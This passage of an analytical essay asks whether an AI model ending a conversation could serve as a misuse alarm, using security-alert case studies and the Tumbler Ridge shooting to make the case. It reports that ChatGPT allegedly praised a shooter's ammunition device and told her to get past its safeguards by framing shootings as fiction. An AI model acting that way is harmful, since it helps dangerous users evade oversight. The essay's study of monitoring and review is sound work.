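- The alerts don't recur at regular intervals, as they would if a scheduled task caused them.

They measured each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Subtracting the AUROC from one and multiplying by the number of false alerts gives the average number of false alerts ranked above a real one. The last column below shows this average for 15,000 false alerts.

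| Ranking | Average AUROC | False alerts ahead of a typical real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 7,500 |
| Severity only | 0.72 | 4,200 |
| Best single assumption | 0.87 | 1,950 |
| All five combined | 0.92 | 1,200 |

The combined ranking is a large improvement, but 1,200 false alerts is still a lot to read. In practice, analysts would probably find an attack sooner, because one attack often causes several alerts and they may need to recognize only one. The averages come from eight datasets, most of them from test networks, and the attack at the company was simulated. Uetz and colleagues therefore say ranking has the potential to reduce alert fatigue, but they didn't measure its effect on analysts' fatigue.

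A provider could rank endings in the same way. The assumption about different rules looks the most useful. An account with an ending, a classifier alarm and a login from a new country would rank high. The user who wrote hundreds of chats about fish would not, because those chats would keep setting off the same alarm. Uetz and colleagues included this assumption for a similar reason, since a faulty computer can produce thousands of alerts but usually from only one or two rules.

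### Target in 2013

In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from customers of the US retailer Target, and personal information on up to 70 million people. Target's security software had detected some of the criminals' activity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that draws on news reports and expert analyses, gives the main dates.

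| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12 | Intruders enter Target's network |
| Around November 28 | Antivirus software detects suspicious activity on a server |
| November 30 | Intruders install software for moving the stolen data out, and a detection system made by FireEye raises urgent alerts |
| December 2 | Stolen data begin to leave the network, and more alerts follow |
| December 12 | The US Justice Department contacts Target |
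| December 15 | Target confirms the theft and removes the malicious software from nearly all of its registers |

Target therefore had about two days between the FireEye alerts and the first transfers of stolen data out of its network. A security team in Bangalore received the alerts on November 30 and notified the team at headquarters in Minneapolis, according to *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014). Target's staff misjudged the alerts rather than overlooking them. The company said they had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*.

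In written testimony, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, Mulligan (2014) told the Senate that Target logged more than a billion events a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred for the security team, which opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. Mulligan was Target's chief financial officer, and the company had an interest in describing its security favorably. If these figures are right, the team could at least glance at every event it received, but it may have had more trouble investigating dozens of new cases every day.

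The alert also gave the team little help because FireEye's system labeled the malicious software "malware.binary", a generic name that didn't distinguish it from any other suspicious program. The Senate staff suggest that Target's team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system often raised alarms, but there is no public count of its false alarms. The system also reportedly identified the servers to which the intruders planned to send the data, which would have been a much better reason to investigate than the generic label.

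FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off, so people had to decide whether to act. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because security teams that don't trust their alarms won't let them interrupt the business.

Target may have had another reason for the delay. A court filing by people suing the company alleged that an employee had recognized from an alert that someone was using a service account to access every register in one store. According to CU Times (2015), the filing claimed that Target put off responding to alerts because of Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day. Target strongly denied the allegations.

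### 3CX in 2023

3CX makes telephone software for businesses and has more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023, it unknowingly sent them a version of its desktop app that contained malicious code. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* explains that attackers had broken into the computers 3CX used to build and sign its software. Customers therefore received the malicious app from a company they trusted, with a valid signature.

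On March 22, the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections of 3CX's desktop app. Its software responded to the app's behavior, stopped the installers from running and quarantined them by default. Some customers complained on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne had removed the app. The moderators appeared to treat this as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact SentinelOne, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*.

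3CX did check the alert. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that staff had tested the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many antivirus programs. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes him as saying that VirusTotal "gave our app the all clear", so 3CX considered the alert a false positive. He added that false positives were "not unusual" for internet telephone apps. 3CX repeated the scan a few days later and got the same result.

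Many customers and the firms that managed their security reached the same conclusion. They added the app to their lists of approved programs, according to ReversingLabs, another security company. This was worse than ignoring an alert, because SentinelOne's software had already stopped the malicious app and approving it removed that protection.

On March 29, the security company CrowdStrike published evidence that the app was contacting servers under the attackers' control. In a few cases, it had also seen intruders operating victims' computers directly. Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the problem only after CrowdStrike provided full details. 3CX then urged customers to uninstall the app, a week after the alert that had correctly flagged it.

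A clean VirusTotal result was likely whether or not the alert was correct, because new malicious code may not match anything that antivirus programs have seen before. If the scan clears 99% of innocent apps and 80% of apps with new malicious code, a clean result multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8. If 3CX had put the chance of an attack at 10% before the scan, it should still have put it at about 8% afterward. Scanning again would hardly change that, because the same programs would probably make the same mistake.

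It was also unclear who should determine whether the alerts were correct. Customers asked 3CX, whose moderators sent them to SentinelOne, but 3CX had the evidence about how the app was built. 3CX's forum now has a section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff monitor customers' reports, pass them to the company that created the alert and give feedback. This makes 3CX staff responsible for following up each report. But they would also need to investigate their own software, because the alert might be correct.

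### FireEye in 2020

FireEye, whose system had raised the alerts at Target, discovered an intrusion into its own network in November 2020. A second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, told the US Congress that this often happens when popular new phones come out (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). FireEye's staff followed up anyway and learned that the employee hadn't registered a new phone.

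According to *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), a summary of news reports, the system sent the alert to both the employee and the security team. The attackers already had the employee's username and password, so they could have looked like a legitimate user to most of FireEye's software, but the employee knew whether they had a new phone.

This check contrasts with the VirusTotal scan. Suppose one such alert in 100 comes from an attacker, and employees deny an attacker's phone 99% of the time but mistakenly deny their own only 0.1% of the time. A denial then multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, which raises the probability from 1% to about 91%. The alert probably had low precision because it had many innocent causes, but one question was enough to separate most of them from an attack.

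More than 100 employees then worked on the investigation. They traced the intrusion to a server running Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. They reverse-engineered the software and found hidden code in its updates that installed malicious software. FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12 and the next day published ways to detect the code. According to Mandia, the campaign had breached dozens of organizations and left thousands more vulnerable, and none of them knew until someone told them.

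The alert didn't stop the attackers from accessing tools that FireEye used to test its customers' security. FireEye also investigates break-ins professionally, so it had unusually good staff and equipment for following up on the alert. An ordinary company could have asked the employee the same question but might never have found the code in Orion.

All three cases are also famous because of how they ended. People rarely write about the thousands of alerts that a team correctly dismissed in the same week, so the cases can show how a response succeeds or fails, but not how often.

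### Decoy credentials

A company can avoid most false alarms by creating an alert that nobody has a legitimate reason to trigger. One way is to plant decoy credentials, which are a username and password that look useful but belong to no one. An administrator might leave them in a file on a server, where an intruder searching for passwords would find them. No employee needs them for work, so any attempt to log in with them is suspicious.

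Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem because ordinary activity hardly ever touches them. A company might have a million legitimate logins a day, but none of those should use the decoy account. An alert can still have an innocent cause, such as a curious employee or a security test.

Suppose a company has ten intrusions over several years. Intruders try the decoy in three of them, and employees try it by accident twice. Three of the five alarms are real, a precision of 60%, even though the decoy missed seven intrusions. If the company's ordinary logins doubled but nobody new found the decoy, its precision would stay the same. An alarm that checks every login would probably produce twice as many false alarms.

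Decoys can also meet a security team's other needs. The company knows what the account is for because it created the account as a trap. It can record which computer the attempt came from, ask that computer's user about it, and put the person who planted the decoy in charge of the alarm.

An equivalent for a chatbot is difficult to make because people have innocent reasons to type almost anything. The closest might be the text of a well-known jailbreak, which few people would write by accident, but researchers and curious users also paste it in. A provider could plant a fake password among the files that an AI agent can reach and watch for attempts to use it. That might catch an agent helping with a break-in, but not someone asking for instructions to make a toxic gas.

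### How a conversation ending compares

An alert is most likely to help when it has few innocent causes, gives enough context, and can be quickly checked. It also helps if a particular person is responsible for the alert and the team uses feedback to remove rules that don't work. Strength in one of these conditions can make up for weakness in another. FireEye's alert had many innocent causes, but a quick check could decisively distinguish them from an attack. An alarm from a decoy has so few innocent causes that the team can investigate every one thoroughly.

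The table shows rough scores for an ending recorded only as a line in a log and for one sent to an assigned reviewer with the transcript and a reason.

| Condition | Log line only | With transcript, reason and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Few innocent causes | Poor | Fair |
| Enough context | Poor | Good |
| Quick check that settles the matter | Poor | Usually poor |
| Named owner | Poor | Good |
| Feedback that removes bad rules | Poor | Fair |

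The provider can improve the first score by filtering out endings that the user requested. But models in the 2025 study also left because of role-play, disgust and accurate corrections, and those endings are harder to filter out. Having the model record its reason for leaving would help if the reason were accurate, which is uncertain.

The main strength of an ended chat as an alarm is the context it gives the reviewer. Staff at Target received a generic name for a suspicious program, whereas a reviewer of an ended chat can read in ordinary language what the user asked for, how the model replied and what led up to the ending. The transcript may still leave out what matters most, for example if an attacker divided the work among many sessions, so the reviewer should also see the account's other recent alarms.

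The lack of a decisive check is the most serious weakness. FireEye could ask an employee about a phone, but asking a user whether they meant harm would achieve little, because an attacker and an honest novelist would both say no. If 95% of attackers and 99% of innocent users denied it, a denial would lower the odds of an attack by only about 4%. The supposed journalist in Mehta's test might have been able to prove where they worked, but that would take much longer than asking one question and wouldn't show what they planned to do with the model's answer.

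Some checks could still help a reviewer judge whether an alert reflects an attack. The reviewer could search for the same unusual text in other accounts. Finding it in 20 accounts opened the same day would point to an organized attempt, though it could also be a jailbreak spreading on social media. If the provider suspected that someone had stolen an account, it could ask the owner whether they had written the messages. A denial would be useful, especially if the login came from an unfamiliar device, but an attacker using their own account could also deny writing them.

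Ownership is easier for a provider to arrange. Endings could interest the people who study model welfare, investigate misuse or handle complaints, and as at 3CX, each group might assume that the alarm was someone else's problem. The provider could make one misuse reviewer responsible for closing each case and let that reviewer send mistaken endings to the team that trains the model. The reviewer would need enough time to do this properly, because naming an owner would help little if hundreds of cases went unread.

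Feedback is harder to apply to a model's decision to leave than to a detection rule, because nobody can edit the decision directly. If reviewers found that a certain kind of story kept causing false alarms, the provider would have to change the model's training or instructions, which could also affect when it ends other conversations. Changing which endings reach a reviewer would be simpler, and the model could still leave an unpleasant but harmless conversation without causing anyone extra work.

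That filter would need maintenance as well. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exceptions added to detection rules to suppress false positives accumulate and persist. An exception for novelists or known researchers could outlast the reason for it, and would help anyone who stole a researcher's account. The provider could give every exception an expiry date and have reviewers read a few of the ended conversations it hides. If the reviewers found attacks, the provider could remove the exception early.

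## What happens after an account is flagged

A correct alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the account, but a provider would face the same decisions if the alarm came from a model ending a conversation.

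### The decision in June 2025

About two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral.

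Some employees apparently disagreed. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that the company's leaders decided against calling the police (*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). A separate lawsuit by British Columbia alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the leaders who overruled the safety team (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). No court has tested these claims yet.

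Reviewers had already looked at the flagged account, so a second alarm in June 2025 would probably have changed little. The dispute is therefore about the threshold for the next step after review.

Detection failed later, when Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, even though the company has a system for spotting banned users who return. If the model had ended a conversation on the second account, someone might have connected the two accounts, but the model may have had no reason to end one. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). ChatGPT also reportedly told her how to get past its safeguards by presenting mass shootings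 as fiction.

Even a model that recognized the danger might not have raised an alarm if it followed Claude's rule against ending a conversation when someone may be at risk. A provider could address this by letting the model request a review without ending the conversation.

OpenAI plans to do almost the opposite by having ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Those endings could alert reviewers to people Claude would keep talking to, but they would also cut off people the conversation might have calmed. OpenAI describes the measure as automated, and a separate classifier could decide when to end a conversation instead of the model.

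### A lower threshold for calling the police

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The main change is in what reviewers can accept as evidence of risk. The threshold still sounds much the same, since OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) reserves referrals for "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

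OpenAI began revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so it may have loosened them before the shooting. If it did, checking old bans against the new criteria could have led to a referral in time. A provider that lowers its threshold should therefore reopen cases that didn't meet the old one.

A lower threshold also leads to police referrals for more people who aren't planning anything. OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about 800 a year at that rate. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The other numbers below are invented, based on the assumption that OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that ten of the account owners are planning an attack.

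| Rule for referral | People referred | Planning an attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all known | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Flexible criteria | 800 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Every banned account | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

Here the flexible criteria catch five more attackers than the strict rule, but they also refer 775 more people who weren't planning an attack to the police. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show the real tradeoff. It plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027, and the most useful number in them would be the share of referrals that the police found credible.

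### Lawsuits and inquiries

In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on September 21. By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss them all.

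One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT acted like a psychotherapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

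If a court decided that flagging a dangerous user creates a duty to warn, every record of a model ending a conversation could become evidence against a provider that did nothing. Some providers might then review these records more carefully, while others might stop keeping them. Courts could discourage providers from stopping by also holding them responsible for failing to look for dangerous users.

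On December 3, the judge ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general had earlier complained that OpenAI refused to share the logs with the province. Outsiders may soon be able to judge part of what the reviewers saw, but they will already know about the shooting, which tends to make warning signs look more obvious than they were.

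The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behavior, so the investigation may not settle when a company should call the police. A coroner's inquest will follow the criminal investigation, and the premier has said a public inquiry is possible "if necessary", CTV News reported.

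### Six possible responses

A provider that used conversation endings as an alarm could respond in at least six ways, from keeping a record to calling the police. The last column of the table suggests the minimum evidence for each response, based on judgment rather than an established standard.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to an innocent user | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | A stored record that could leak or reach a court | One ending |
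| Add to a risk score | Suspicion that the user can't see or contest | An ending the user didn't request, with an expiry date |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private chat | An ending plus a recorded reason or another signal |
| Restriction | Hours or days without access | A reviewer's finding, or an automated signal with high measured precision |
| Ban | Loss of the account, its history and perhaps paid work | A clear violation in the transcript, with a right of appeal |
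| Police referral | Police at the door, with a risk of injury | A credible threat, assessed by specialists, and a check on who wrote it |

Even keeping a log puts users' privacy at risk, because it could be disclosed in a lawsuit. In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, the judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that a US law against disclosing electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. The logs in that case are central to a dispute about eight deaths, so the ruling doesn't mean that an ordinary novelist's chats will become public. A provider can limit the risk by deleting old records of ended conversations that led to no further action.

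More severe responses generally need stronger evidence because mistakes do more harm. If p is the probability that the user is dangerous, a response is worthwhile when

p > harm to an innocent user / (harm to an innocent user + harm prevented)

Suppose a wrongful ban does a quarter as much harm as a justified ban prevents. A ban would then require the probability of an attack to be above 20%. If having a stranger read a chat does only a fiftieth as much harm as catching an attack prevents, a probability of about 2% is enough for a review. In the example of ten million conversations a day, 8% of endings involved an attack, so an ending would justify a review but not a ban.

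Although a massacre is much worse than a mistaken police visit, the formula doesn't clearly favor calling the police on very weak evidence. The police can't prevent every attack they hear about, which reduces the expected benefit of calling them. The 8% also covers attacks of every kind, including fraud, so the share of endings that point to planned violence would be much smaller.

Human review invades privacy more than it may seem to, because most of the people affected are innocent. The team in the earlier example had to read 886 innocent conversations a day to find 74 attacks. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a woman who felt as if she "read people’s diaries for a living", and a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, but reviewers can consider the surrounding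 conversation and the user's behavior over time. A less intrusive procedure would start with the ended chat and open others only if that chat contained something worrying.

Restrictions suit uncertain evidence better than bans because they can end automatically. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced warnings for people who try to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also released an image classifier for this material. At one company that tried it, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, so automatic bans would have removed about four times as many users.

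A ban can also make the provider lose information. After OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account, it could no longer watch what she did there, and it didn't recognize that the second account was hers. Another option is to tell someone close to the user. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when reviewers see signs of acute distress, though an alert could endanger a teenager with a violent parent.

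If a provider refers flagged accounts to the police, someone could trigger a false alarm on purpose. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else and write violent threats to ChatGPT so that police raid that person's home. An impostor could do the same with an alarm triggered when a model ends a conversation. Before calling the police, the provider should look for evidence that the person it plans to report wrote the messages, although an urgent threat may leave little time.

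Anthropic also sometimes contacts the police. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the company voluntarily reported two Claude conversations within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. In one of the conversations, a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

### Should leaving have consequences for the user?

In a 2025 essay, reposted as Eleos' *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights*, Robert Long of Eleos AI Research doubts that Claude is conscious but tentatively supports giving it a limited ability to end conversations. Eleos favors welfare measures that also serve other purposes, avoid high costs and risks, and keep options open as people learn more.

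Using the exit as a security alarm would give it another purpose at little extra cost. But penalties would introduce the kind of risk that Eleos wants to avoid, because someone could lose their account over a false alarm. A company that relied on endings to enforce its rules would also find it harder to let its models leave more freely, since every change would affect who gets punished. Anthropic designed the feature so that an ending doesn't affect the user's other conversations, and automatic penalties would remove that protection.

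Welfare is another argument for penalties, because a user who torments Claude can start again in a new chat. Lawfare has published an argument that if anything about a language model has welfare, it is probably the instance (the separate copy running in one conversation) rather than the model as a whole. On that view, a ban could protect the instance in the next chat, which ending the current one does not do.

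Penalties might also lead developers to discourage models from leaving. Each ending could bring a review, an appeal or a lawsuit, and the easiest way to avoid these would be to tell the model to stay. The model itself might also stay with a user who seemed rude but harmless if leaving could get that user banned. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also take away some of the freedom that the feature was supposed to provide. Alternatively, the model might leave more readily because a ban could protect other people.

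No published experiment seems to have tested these arguments about how penalties affect a model's decision to leave. Ensign and colleagues told models that the models' choice would not affect the current conversation, so their results don't answer the question. Researchers could run the same conversations under three sets of instructions, telling the model that leaving has no consequences for the user, that a reviewer will read the chat if it leaves, or that the user may lose their account if it leaves. To reliably measure a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, they would need nearly 400 harmful conversations for each set of instructions, plus innocent ones to measure false alarms.

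A provider could reduce the conflict by letting the model's decision to end a conversation lead to a review but never directly to a penalty. The reviewer would judge the user's messages as if the model had continued the conversation, and the provider could truthfully tell the model this.
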